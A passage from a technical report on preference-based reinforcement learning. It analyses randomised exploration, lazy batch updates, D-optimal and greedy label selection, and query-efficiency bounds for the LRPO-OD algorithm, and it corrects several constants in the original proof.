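Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such numbers because the total reward is a sum over steps, so it can improve a policy one decision at a time. The estimated improvement is also such a sum, but the bonus is not, because it depends on the length of a vector of average features. Whether an action raises the bonus therefore depends on what the policy does everywhere else.

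The bonus is a convex function of $\phi(\pi)$, which makes it difficult to maximise because it can have many separate peaks. Suppose there is one feature, policies can give it any average value from $-1$ to 2, and the comparison policy gives it 0. The bonus is then proportional to the distance from 0. A method that starts at $-0.5$ and improves in small steps ends at $-1$ and never reaches 2, where the bonus is twice as large. With ten features, there can be 1,024 combinations of extreme values to check. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that convex maximisation is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently. They also cite a 2021 result by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor that optimising such bonuses is intractable even when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known.

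### Randomised exploration

A learner that explores at random replaces the bonus with noise in the reward parameter. It draws

$$\tilde\theta\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\;\beta^2V^{-1}\big)$$

and calls the RL oracle to train a policy for $\tilde\theta$ as if it were the true parameter. The method is a form of Thompson sampling, which in its original version draws from a Bayesian posterior distribution. With the lopsided design matrix, the draw has a standard deviation of $0.30\beta$ in the first weight and $\beta$ in the second, so the trained policies vary mostly in how they treat the second feature.

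The draw can be written as $\tilde\theta=\hat\theta+\beta V^{-1/2}z$, where $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussians. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the improvement under $\tilde\theta$ is the estimated improvement plus $\beta\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}}$ times a standard Gaussian. This is the optimistic score with a random multiplier on the bonus. But for a given $z$, the improvement is linear in $\phi(\pi)$, so the oracle can handle it as an ordinary reward function.

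The multiplier can be negative, in which case the learner may undervalue exactly the policies it should try. The regret analysis therefore needs a minimum probability of an optimistic draw. Let

$$\Delta(\theta)=\max_\pi\,\langle\theta,\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\rangle$$

be the largest improvement on the comparison policy that any policy achieves under $\theta$. A draw is optimistic if $\Delta(\tilde\theta)\ge\Delta(\theta^*)$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show, following earlier work on bandits, that this happens with probability at least $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})\approx 0.086$ as long as the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…).

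The proof is geometric. $\Delta$ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so it reaches its largest value over the ellipsoid at some point $\bar\theta$ on the edge. Rescale the space so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1 around $\hat\theta$ and the draw becomes $z$. The plane that touches the ball at $\bar\theta$ is at distance 1 from the centre. Because $\Delta$ is convex and its maximum over the ball is at $\bar\theta$, it is at least $\Delta(\bar\theta)$ everywhere beyond this plane. Any draw that lands there is optimistic, since $\Delta(\bar\theta)\ge\Delta(\theta^*)$.

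Landing beyond the plane requires only that the component of $z$ in a single direction be at least 1. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1 with probability 0.159, and 0.086 is a convenient lower bound. The probability does not shrink as $d$ grows, because only one direction matters. The learner never has to find $\bar\theta$, which would require solving a hard convex maximisation problem.

### The extra factor of √d

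Randomised exploration is easier to compute than optimism but has a weaker regret bound. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds for optimistic algorithms in linear bandits grow like $d\sqrt T$, while those for randomised ones typically grow like $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ is about 3.2 with 10 features and 10 with 100.

The factor arises because a Gaussian vector with $d$ components typically has length $\sqrt d$, so most draws land about $\sqrt d$ times as far from $\hat\theta$ as the edge of the ellipsoid. For $d=10$, fewer than one draw in 5,000 falls inside the ellipsoid. The oracle then trains a policy to exploit whatever the draw overvalues, so the proof must allow for value errors up to the full length of the noise. The RPO bound also divides part of the regret by the probability of optimism, which makes that part about 12 times larger but does not change how it grows.

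Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, show that the factor is avoidable in some problems. They leave out the multiplication by $\beta$, which itself grows like $\sqrt d$, so typical draws land near the edge of the ellipsoid. For linear bandits whose action set is smooth and strongly convex, such as a ball, they prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T\log T$. On such a set, every small change in the parameter changes the chosen action slightly. Even draws that are not optimistic therefore vary the action in a way that provides information, and these small changes add little regret. The proof relies on the average information gained from the draws rather than on the draws being optimistic.

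Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that these assumptions do not directly apply to their setting. With finitely many states and actions, the average features of all policies form a polytope, a shape with corners and flat faces. A small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the best policy at the same corner, so the learner may see no variation. Narrow draws can then fail badly. Abeille and colleagues cite constructions by other researchers in which Thompson sampling without the wider draws has regret proportional to the number of rounds, because the learner keeps choosing a "trap" action that adds regret and reveals nothing.

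Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, later tested narrow draws on a shortest-path problem, with mixed results. This problem resembles planning in a Markov decision process more than choosing a point in a ball does. Narrow draws had much lower regret than wide ones over 250,000 rounds, but their regret grew roughly like $d^{1.5}$ as the number of features rose from 15 to 25, whereas the results on the ball agreed with the predicted growth in proportion to $d$. Narrow draws may well work better in practice, but using them means giving up the guarantee.

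Kitamura and colleagues also propose using more computation to get closer to optimism. Their simplest method optimises for a draw and for its mirror image on the other side of $\hat\theta$, then keeps whichever action has the higher score. This makes the score optimistic on average and simplifies the proof, but it needs one extra oracle call per round and the bound still grows like $d^{3/2}$. An extended version takes $N$ draws with their mirror images and approaches full optimism as $N$ grows. With $N=d$, its regret grew roughly in proportion to $d$ in their tests, although a guarantee for any finite $N$ remains open. These results are for bandits with observed rewards. If LRPO-OD adopted the extended version with ten features and $N=10$, it would need 20 oracle calls per round, or 20,000 over 1,000 rounds. This could make sense if training a policy takes seconds, but hardly if it takes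 hours.

### The LRPO-OD loop

LRPO-OD combines random draws with the determinant rule. The user supplies $T$, $\delta$, the constant $C$ and a $\lambda$ greater than 1. The design matrix and the running matrix both start at $\lambda I$, and the set of stored comparisons starts empty. In each round, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It checks the determinant of the running matrix $W$. If the determinant has not yet grown by the factor $1+C$, the algorithm goes straight to step 5.
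2. Label selection: it chooses which comparisons of the finished batch to have labelled, using a greedy form of D-optimal design, and sends these queries to the judges all at once.
3. It adds the labelled comparisons to the design matrix $V$ and refits $\hat\theta$ to all labels collected since the start.
4. It calls the oracle with the new $\hat\theta$ to train the comparison policy $\pi'$, and empties the store.
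5. It draws $\tilde\theta_t$ from the Gaussian distribution around $\hat\theta$, with the covariance $\beta^2V^{-1}$ from the last update.
6. It calls the oracle with $\tilde\theta_t$ to train the exploring policy $\pi_t$.
7. It runs $\pi_t$ and $\pi'$ once each, stores the two trajectories and adds their $xx^\top$ to $W$.

In the first round after an update, step 7 resets $W$ to $V$. This removes unlabelled comparisons from $W$, which is correct because they gave the learner no information about $\theta^*$.

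The published pseudocode sets the comparison policy only during an update, so the first batch has none. A user can fix this by starting with $\hat\theta=0$. Every policy has the same value under this estimate, so any initial comparison policy is optimal under it, which is all that the regret proof requires.

Within a batch, the reward estimate, the design matrix and the comparison policy stay fixed, but the random draw and the exploring policy change every round. "Lazy" therefore refers to collecting feedback and refitting the reward model, but not to training policies.

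Using the best policy under $\hat\theta$ as the comparison policy $\pi'$, instead of the previous exploring policy as in RPO, keeps the regret from $\pi'$ small. Under $\hat\theta$, the exploring policy $\pi_t$ can be better than $\pi'$ by at most the oracle's tolerance $\varepsilon$. Any further true advantage must come from the error in $\hat\theta$, which the ellipsoid limits to $\beta\,\|\phi(\pi_t)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}}$. The proof already has to control this same measure of uncertainty for the exploring policy.

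The argument for optimism also holds when the estimate is frozen. The ellipsoid from the last update still contains $\theta^*$ with high probability, so each new draw has at least an 8.6% chance of being optimistic. The draws within a batch are independent once the estimate is fixed, so the probability that none of 50 draws is optimistic is at most about 1%.

### Freezing the draw as well

The shortcut considered earlier, keeping one exploring policy for a whole batch, means using the same random draw until the next update. The following example, which is original to this report, shows how this can go wrong.

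Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and one feature. The environment is deterministic, so A always produces a trajectory with feature value 0 and B always produces one with feature value 1. The true weight is $\theta^*=1$, which makes B better by 1. The learner starts with $\lambda=1$, $\hat\theta=0$ and A as its comparison policy.

With probability one half, the first draw is negative. The oracle then returns A, so the learner compares A with itself and gets $x=0$. The running matrix does not change, so its determinant does not grow and no update occurs. Without an update there is no new draw, so every later round is identical. The learner never requests a label, and its regret increases by 1 every round. Because this happens in half of all runs, no regret bound that grows more slowly than $T$ can hold with probability above one half.

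A smaller $C$ does not help, because the determinant never grows. Wider draws do not help either, because a Gaussian centred at zero is negative half the time whatever its width. In the bandit constructions, by contrast, learners get trapped when their draws are too narrow.

In LRPO-OD, the same learner draws again in the second round and again has an even chance of running B. On average it loses one round before the first informative comparison, and the chance of running A 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. In larger problems too, the probability of optimism guarantees that the learner does not keep making uninformative comparisons forever. Whenever the comparison policy $\pi'$ is not the best one, $\Delta(\theta^*)$ is positive. An optimistic draw then makes some other policy look strictly better than $\pi'$, and an exact oracle returns a policy with different features. With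 deterministic features, the learner therefore waits at most about 12 rounds on average for a comparison with $x\neq 0$.

An optimistic learner also avoids the trap, even if it keeps its policies fixed for a whole batch, as the lazy version of OFUL keeps its parameter. A randomised learner needs repeated draws. In the example, A scores 0 and B scores $0+\beta$, so an optimistic learner runs B from the first round. With $C=1$, the update comes after two comparisons. More generally, suppose the comparison policy is the best one under $\hat\theta$ but is actually worse than the best policy by $g$. The highest optimistic score is then at least $g$. No policy has a positive estimated improvement, so the bonus must be at least $g$, which gives $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}\ge g/\beta$. Repeating the same comparison $n$ times multiplies the determinant by $1+n\|x\|_{V^{-1}}^2$, so the update comes no later than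 the first round in which $n$ exceeds $C\beta^2/g^2$, which is the fifth round for $C=1$, $\beta=2$ and $g=1$.

Few real environments are fully deterministic. If chance events make two runs of the same policy differ, $x$ is nonzero, so the determinant grows and eventually triggers an update. A frozen draw is then less dangerous, but a bad one still stays in use until its batch ends, which can take hundreds of rounds late in a run.

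A team could compromise by keeping each draw for $m$ rounds and then making a new one, whether or not there has been an update. This divides the number of exploring policies to train by about $m$. In the example, it raises the average loss before the first informative comparison from 1 to $m$. The regret theorem for LRPO-OD does not cover this variant. A team could also make a new draw whenever $x^\top V^{-1}x$ stays close to zero, which it can check without any labels. Values near zero are not always a problem, because a learner that has found the best policy will also keep comparing it with itself. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart from the features alone, so it should keep making new draws in both.

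## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

At an update, the learner must choose which comparisons from a stored batch to send to the judges. It can choose before anyone has judged a pair because the design matrix depends only on features. Statisticians call this kind of problem optimal experimental design. Given a list of possible measurements and a budget for $n$ of them, they decide how often to take each one to make the estimate as accurate as possible.

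### D-optimal design

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of feature differences $x$ that the learner could have labelled, and suppose that they span all $d$ directions. A design $\pi$ assigns each $x$ a share $\pi(x)$ of the labels. A D-optimal design maximises

$$\log\det V(\pi),\qquad V(\pi)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\pi(x)\,xx^\top .$$

The volume of the confidence ellipsoid shrinks as the determinant grows, so this design gives the smallest ellipsoid for a given number of labels and a fixed $\beta$. A small volume alone would not be reassuring, since a long, thin ellipsoid can have a small volume and still leave one direction almost untested. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 excludes this. Under a D-optimal design,

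$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\;x^\top V(\pi)^{-1}x \;=\; d ,$$

and no other design achieves a smaller maximum. The design with the smallest ellipsoid is therefore also the one with the smallest worst-case uncertainty about any comparison on the list.

Under any design $\pi$, the average of $x^\top V(\pi)^{-1}x$, weighted by $\pi$, is the trace of $V(\pi)^{-1}V(\pi)$, which is $d$, so the maximum is at least $d$. Moving a little weight to a particular $x$ changes the log-determinant of $V(\pi)$ at the rate $x^\top V(\pi)^{-1}x-d$. If this rate were positive for some $x$, moving weight there would increase the log-determinant. A design that maximises the log-determinant therefore has $x^\top V(\pi)^{-1}x \le d$ for every $x$, so the maximum is exactly $d$.

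With $n$ labels split in these proportions, the learner's error in estimating the reward difference of any listed comparison is at most about $\beta\sqrt{d/n}$. Suppose there are two kinds of comparison, $x=(1,0)$ and $x=(0,1)$. If 90 of 100 labels go to the first kind, the worst-case error is $\beta\sqrt{1/10}\approx0.32\beta$. An even split, which is D-optimal, reduces it to about $0.14\beta$.

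### One design for a whole dataset

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem directly to language models. Given a set of prompts with several answers each, its method, ODPO, computes a nearly D-optimal design over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. ODPO then has annotators label each pair a number of times proportional to its weight in the design, and fits the reward model once, after collecting all the labels.

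The guarantee bounds the simple regret, which is how far the fitted model's top-ranked answer falls short of the best one, on the prompt where this gap is largest. This regret is at most the parameter error, measured in the norm of $V$, times the largest $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$ on the list. The parameter error is of order $\sqrt d$, and the design keeps the other factor near $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the simple regret is of order $d/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms. Scheid and colleagues prove that, for $d\ge16$ and $n\ge d^2$, no way of selecting $n$ pairs can guarantee a better order.

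The upper bound has large constants. With $d=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, it falls below 2, the largest shortfall the assumptions permit, only at about 1.2 million labels. The result supports the choice of design, but a team can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

Two features of this setting are missing in online RLHF. The first is a complete list of candidates. In a Markov decision process, the learner finds out which trajectories are possible only by running policies. The list matters because, as Scheid and colleagues show, no algorithm can guarantee that the simple regret goes to zero if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses them. The second is an objective, simple regret, that ignores the quality of the answers people judge. Scheid and colleagues reason that rating two bad answers harms nobody, whereas an online learner adds to its regret whenever it runs a bad policy.

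### Greedy selection in LRPO-OD

LRPO-OD uses design for a smaller task. The policies have already run, and the regret of those rounds is already fixed. The algorithm only has to improve the existing matrix $V$ with labels on pairs from the finished batch. Finding the best allocation of a fixed number of labels is a hard combinatorial problem, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues select greedily:

1. Find the pair whose $xx^\top$ would increase $\det V$ most. This is the pair with the largest $x^\top V^{-1}x$, the one about which the learner is most uncertain.
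2. Put it on the list of queries and add its $xx^\top$ to $V$. The pair stays available, so the algorithm can choose it again.
3. Stop when $\det V$ reaches $\det W$, the determinant that labelling every pair once would give, or when the list is as long as the batch.

Suppose $V=I$ and a batch has nine pairs with $x=(1,0)$ followed by one with $x=(0,1)$. With $C=9$, the tenth pair triggers the update. Labelling all ten would give the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$, whose determinant is 20. Greedy selection alternates between the two kinds, raising the determinant to 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16 and 20. Selection stops after seven labels, four on the first kind and three on the second, with $V=\mathrm{diag}(5,4)$.

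The two matrices have equal determinants but give different uncertainties for individual comparisons. The selected labels halve the largest value of $x^\top V^{-1}x$ from 0.5 to 0.25, but double the value for the first kind of pair from 0.1 to 0.2. If the policies keep producing mostly pairs of the first kind, the estimate for a typical comparison is more uncertain than it would have been with all ten labels.

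With $n$ choices, greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the log-determinant. This follows from a 1978 result on submodular functions, which are functions with diminishing returns. The log-determinant is submodular because a new label raises it by $\log(1+x^\top V^{-1}x)$, which cannot increase as $V$ grows. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues require $\lambda>1$ for this step, but diminishing returns hold for any positive $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, the log-determinant is never negative, so the 63% guarantee also applies to the log-determinant itself and not just to the gain.

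The guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant. If the best selection would multiply the determinant by 20, the greedy one is guaranteed to multiply it by at least $20^{0.63}\approx6.6$, not by 63% of 20. The LRPO-OD paper's proof of the update count has an error at this step. It gives $\det W/(1-1/e)$, about 1.58 times $\det W$, as a lower bound on $\det V$ after selection. In the example this would be a factor of 31.6, but even the best selection only reaches 20.

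Greedy selection can even end below the threshold. Take $V=I$ and three pairs with $x=(1,0)$, $(0.7,0.49)$ and $(0.7,-0.49)$. Labelling each once gives a determinant of 4.41. The greedy procedure chooses the first pair twice and then one of the others, which gives 4.21 and uses the full budget of three labels. One fix is to label every pair once whenever greedy selection fails to reach the threshold within the budget. The learner can check for this failure before sending any queries, and the fix needs no extra labels.

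A more practical weakness is that the determinant does not account for how predictable a label is. Suppose there is one feature with true weight 1. A pair with $x=5$ adds 25 to $V$ and a pair with $x=1$ adds only 1, so greedy selection picks the first, even though its label is more than 99% certain in advance. In the logistic model, the information in a label about the weight is $x^2$ times the slope of $\sigma$ at the reward difference, which is 0.17 for $x=5$ and 0.20 for $x=1$. The regret bound allows for such cases through $\kappa$, but the selection rule does not avoid them. A team could multiply each $xx^\top$ by the slope at the current estimate when selecting pairs. The published guarantee does not cover this variant, and a poor early estimate could lead to poor selections.

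### Who supplies the repeat labels

In the ten-pair example, the four labels of the first kind can go to four different pairs. There is only one pair of the second kind, so it needs three labels. Without such repeats, the learner would have to label the whole batch. Removing any pair from $W$ changes its determinant to

$$\det(W-xx^\top)=\det W\,\big(1-x^\top W^{-1}x\big),$$

which is smaller than $\det W$ whenever $x\neq0$. No selection that leaves out a pair with a nonzero $x$ can therefore reach the threshold, unless it labels some other pair more than once.

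Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' optimisation problem allows repeats, but part of their proof considers only subsets of the batch, in which each pair appears at most once. They do not specify who gives the repeat labels. Their model treats every label as an independent draw with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$, but a person who sees the same two trajectories three times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. In the example, the learner would then compute an uncertainty of $0.5\beta$ for the second weight when it should be $0.71\beta$, so its confidence ellipsoid would be too small.

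Different annotators can supply independent labels if the team draws a person at random from a large pool for every query. The probability in the model is then the share of the pool that prefers the first trajectory. This is feasible for a language model with hundreds of annotators, but not for a household robot meant to learn its owner's preferences. With a fixed panel of three people, the answers to one pair may be independent of each other, but a fourth label on that pair adds little, and their personal tastes affect every estimate.

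Repeated labels can still mislead the learner when the pool is larger. Suppose that late in a run $V=\mathrm{diag}(500,10)$ and $C=1$, and that a batch contains 410 pairs with $x=(1,0)$ and one with $x=(0,1)$. Greedy selection reaches the threshold with 11 labels instead of 411, but all 11 are for the pair with $x=(0,1)$. If one of that pair's trajectories shows something the features do not record, such as a robot arm brushing against a cup, all 11 annotators may react to it, and the learner would attribute their reaction to the second feature. It would be safer to limit the number of labels per pair, or to collect more pairs that differ in this feature, although the additional rounds may add regret.

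A team that cannot get independent repeats could lower the threshold instead. In the ten-pair example, three pairs of the first kind and the single pair of the second kind give a determinant of 8. These four labels provide $\log 8/\log 20$, or 69%, of the gain in log-determinant from all ten.

### Fewer labels per update

Design reduces the number of labels in a batch, but it does not lower the bound on the number of updates. That bound holds because the log-determinant can grow only by a limited amount over a run, and each update adds at least $\log(1+C)$ if selection reaches the threshold. Repeated pairs do not raise the limit, since the learner never requests more labels than there are pairs in the batch. The earlier bound on updates therefore also holds for LRPO-OD with the fix described above. Without the fix, a batch might add only 63% of $\log(1+C)$, and the bound would be up to 1.58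 times as large.

Design can even bring the next update forward in a particular run. Suppose that every pair after the ten-pair batch has $x=(1,0)$. With $C=9$, the next update comes when the determinant exceeds 200, which takes 46 rounds starting from $\mathrm{diag}(5,4)$ and 91 starting from $\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$. The balanced matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(5,4)$, gets there sooner because its entry for the second feature is larger, so each new pair adds 4 to the determinant rather than 2.

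The number of labels saved by choosing comparisons depends on how much the pairs in the batch differ. With one feature and $x=1$ for every pair, it saves none, because matching the information from 256 rounds takes 256 labels. If half the pairs have $x=1$ and the other half $x=0.1$, repeating the pairs with $x=1$ saves nearly half the labels. In the cart-pole experiment of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, selection reduced the number of queries considerably.

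### Querying only when the answer is uncertain

A learner can also decide about each comparison as it arrives and request a label only if it is uncertain enough about the answer. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun measure this uncertainty by drawing two reward parameters from the same Gaussian around the estimate and calculating how much the two disagree, on average, about the pair's reward difference. The learner requests a label if this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. For a linear reward, the average is $1.13\,s\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, where $s$ is the scale of the draws. Sampling is useful when the reward is not linear, as in their second algorithm, which draws reward functions from a Bayesian posterior.

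The determinant argument bounds the number of queries under such a rule. If the learner requests a label only when $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$ exceeds some $\Gamma$, each label multiplies $\det V$ by more than $1+\Gamma^2$. Since $V$ contains only labelled pairs, $n$ labels must satisfy

$$(1+\Gamma^2)^n\le\Big(1+\frac{nX^2}{\lambda d}\Big)^d .$$

For small $\Gamma$, this limits $n$ to the order of $d/\Gamma^2$, up to a logarithm, however many rounds the learner runs.

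In rounds without a label, the learner accepts a remaining error of order $\varepsilon$, which adds to the regret. Wu and Sun prove their regret bound for linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The bound has one term of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt d$ and another that grows like $\sqrt T$, and the number of queries is of order $d^4/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out $\kappa$ and logarithms. Setting $\varepsilon=T^{-b}$ with $b$ at most 1/2 gives regret of order $T^{1-b}$ with $T^{2b}$ queries. For a million rounds, the powers of $T$ alone are as follows.

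| $b$ | Regret, order of | Queries, order of |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers leave out the factor $d^4$, which is 10,000 for ten features. With this factor included, the query bound exceeds the number of rounds in every row, so it guarantees no saving. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose.

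The threshold rule also refits the reward model after every label. A run with 10,000 queries may therefore stop up to 10,000 times to wait for an annotator, while LRPO-OD sends its queries in batches, and the number of batches grows only like $d\log T$. The threshold rule suits a team whose labels are expensive but arrive quickly.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, bound both regret and the number of queries by quantities that do not grow with $T$. They study a contextual dueling bandit, where the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, in each round and picks two actions, such as answers. They assume that in every context, every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least a gap $\Delta>0$. Their algorithm, APPO, chooses one action at random and the other optimistically, and requests a label only if $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$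 exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$ of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$.

In a round without a query, the optimistic action falls short of the best one by at most $2\beta\Gamma$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ with this threshold. Any nonzero shortfall is at least $\Delta$, so the shortfall in these rounds must be zero. All the regret therefore comes from rounds with a query, and there are at most about $d/\Gamma^2$, or $d^2/\Delta^2$, of these. Their regret sums to order $d^2/\Delta$.

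For $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the bounds are on the order of 10,000 queries and 1,000 regret. For $\Delta=0.01$, they rise to about 1,000,000 queries and 10,000 regret. The bounds are only useful once $T$ exceeds $d^2/\Delta^2$. Before that, the query bound is larger than the number of rounds, and Ji and colleagues' regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for the version that queries every pair is at least as good.

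The result also requires the learner to know $\Delta$ in advance to set the threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search if it is unknown. Their definition of regret counts only the optimistic action, on the grounds that a user picks the better of the answers shown. Under the half-and-half definition, the random action would make regret grow in proportion to $T$.

For language models, it is doubtful that $\Delta$ is much larger than zero, because it is the smallest gap over all prompts, and a single prompt with two almost equally good answers makes it tiny. Scheid and colleagues chose simple regret partly because the reward gap between two answers can be arbitrarily close to zero.

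ADPO, the version that Ji and colleagues apply to language models, instead requests a label when the model predicts a small reward difference between the two answers, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, but the explanation beside it and the reported query counts fit this reading. A small predicted difference isn't the same as uncertainty about the reward parameter, so the learner may keep requesting labels for two answers already established to be equally good, and may never check a confident prediction that is wrong. Ji and colleagues state that the theory for APPO does not cover ADPO.

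### How many labels the worst case requires

No selection rule can guarantee low regret with few queries on every problem. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove that any algorithm that guarantees expected regret of order $T^{1-b}$ needs at least on the order of $T^{2b}$ queries on some problem. For regret of order $\sqrt T$, this is on the order of $T$ queries. Their result is for contextual dueling bandits, a special case of online RLHF, and its powers of $T$ match those in Wu and Sun's bounds.

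To see the trade-off, suppose there are two actions and one is better by $\Delta$, but the learner does not know which. At $\Delta=0.01$, the better action wins 50.25% of comparisons, and the excess over 50% equals one standard deviation of the sampling noise only after about 40,000 labels. In general, the learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ labels. With far fewer, it cannot tell which action is better, and in one of the two possible cases it loses on the order of $\Delta T$ over the run. Setting $\Delta=T^{-b}$ makes this loss $T^{1-b}$ and the required number of labels $T^{2b}$.

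The gap that makes the problem hard therefore shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the gap $\Delta$ is fixed, on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ labels are enough to identify the better answer, however long the run. This is why the bounds of Ji and colleagues don't contradict the lower bound. If $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, their $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries become $d^2T$. Sekhari and colleagues also have an algorithm that benefits from a gap. According to Ji and colleagues, its query bound is larger than theirs by a factor of $A^3$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten candidate answers, that factor is 1,000.

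The lower bound means that LRPO-OD, given its $\sqrt T$ regret guarantee, cannot also guarantee using far fewer than $T$ labels in every problem. It could still reduce the number of labels by a constant factor, such as by half. The lower bound also does not rule out rare updates, because the learner can collect a number of labels proportional to $T$ in a few large batches.

LRPO-OD keeps requesting labels until $\det V$ matches $\det W$, even if the remaining uncertainty is too small to change which policy is best, so it does not exploit a gap when there is one. A team could leave out of $W$ every comparison with $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$ below some threshold $\Gamma$. This would limit the regret added by each skipped round, but total regret could still grow in proportion to $T$ unless $\Gamma$ is small compared with the gap. The published theorem does not cover this change.

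## Proving the regret bound for lazy updates

The regret theorem for LRPO-OD covers a learner that delays its updates, explores at random and labels only selected comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state that, for any $C>0$ and $\lambda>1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T)\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\,d^3\,T\,\log^3(dT/\delta)}\right),$$

and that the number of updates is on the order of $d\log T$. Their bound for RPO, which updates in every round, is the same without the factor $1+C$. The order notation treats $B$, $L$, $\lambda$ and the trajectory length $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ as constants. Several constants in the June 2025 preprint need correcting. The corrections do not change the order of the bound, but anyone who relies on exact values should check them against the version presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

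### What the theorem assumes

The reward has to be linear in the known features. Otherwise, the best policy under the best-fitting weights may be worse than the optimal policy, and collecting more labels cannot close that gap. A gap of 0.01 per round adds up to only 10 over 1,000 rounds, but it adds up to 10,000 over a million rounds, when $\sqrt T$ is only 1,000.

The proof requires the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that two features have true weights 1 and 3, that every comparison differs by one unit in one of them, and that judges press the wrong button 10% of the time. As the learner gathers more labels, its estimates settle near 0.78 and 1.83, and its uncertainty about them shrinks. It then ranks a policy with 2.7 units of the first feature above a policy with one unit of the second, although the second policy is better by 0.3.

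The learner also needs the norm bounds $B$ and $L$ to calculate the radius $\beta$, which sets the width of its random draws. If the norm of $\theta^*$ exceeds $B$, the ellipsoid may not contain $\theta^*$. A very large $B$ would be safer, but $\kappa$ can grow exponentially in $BLH$.

Each label has to be a fresh random draw, given everything that happened before it. Label selection in LRPO-OD meets this condition because it uses only features. Discarding labels that look wrong violates the condition, because whether a label is kept then depends on the answer. The condition also fails if an annotator repeats an earlier answer from memory.

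Finally, the RL oracle has to be accurate on every call. If its policies fall short of optimal by a fixed amount $\eta$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $\eta T$. An inaccurate exploring policy affects only one round, but an inaccurate comparison policy stays in use until the next update. Ordinary training methods such as PPO do not certify that a policy is within a given tolerance of the best, so this is probably the hardest assumption to check in practice.

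### The good events

The proof first sets aside everything that could go wrong by chance. There are five kinds of failure, each with probability at most $\delta/5$:

- The confidence ellipsoid misses $\theta^*$ at some point in the run.
- Some random draw lands more than $c\beta$ away from $\hat\theta$ in the norm of $V$, where $c=\sqrt{2d\log(10dT/\delta)}$.
- The observed trajectories differ much less than they should on average, given the policies that produced them.
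- The oracle misses its tolerance for some exploring policy.
- The oracle misses its tolerance for some comparison policy.

The probabilities of these failures add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ none occurs. The preprint's proof uses four events with probability $\delta/4$ each and leaves out the comparison policies. Its pseudocode uses a share of $\delta/5$, which is small enough to include them.

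The radius of the ellipsoid comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. A known result on logistic regression limits how much better $\hat\theta$ can fit the labels than $\theta^*$ does. With high probability, the difference in log-likelihood is never more than

$$G=\log(5/\delta)+d\,\log\!\big(4eBLH\,t/d\big)$$

after $t$ labels, once $t$ is large enough for the second logarithm to be at least 1. To convert this into a distance, expand the log-likelihood around $\hat\theta$ to second order. The slope of $\sigma$ is at least $1/\kappa$, so each labelled comparison contributes at least $\tfrac{1}{2\kappa}\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,x\rangle^2$ to the difference. Adding up the contributions gives

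$$\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_V^2\;\le\;2\kappa G+4\lambda B^2=\beta^2 .$$

The term $4\lambda B^2$ accounts for the $\lambda I$ in $V$, since $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are at most $2B$ apart. The preprint has $\kappa G$ instead of $2\kappa G$ because it drops the $\tfrac12$ from the expansion. Its ellipsoid can therefore be too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$, and an implementation that relies on the guarantee should use the wider one.

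### Splitting the regret

From here on, the argument assumes that none of the five failures occurs. Let $\pi_t$ be the exploring policy, $\pi'$ the comparison policy and $\bar x_t=\phi(\pi_t)-\phi(\pi')$ the difference of their average features. The regret of $\pi'$ equals the regret of $\pi_t$ plus the true improvement of $\pi_t$ on $\pi'$, so

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[(V^*-V^{\pi_t})+\tfrac12\langle\theta^*,\bar x_t\rangle\Big].$$

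The second part is the comparison policy's additional loss. As shown earlier, it stays small because the oracle trained $\pi'$ for $\hat\theta$:

$$\langle\theta^*,\bar x_t\rangle\le\beta\,\|\bar x_t\|_{V^{-1}}+\varepsilon .$$

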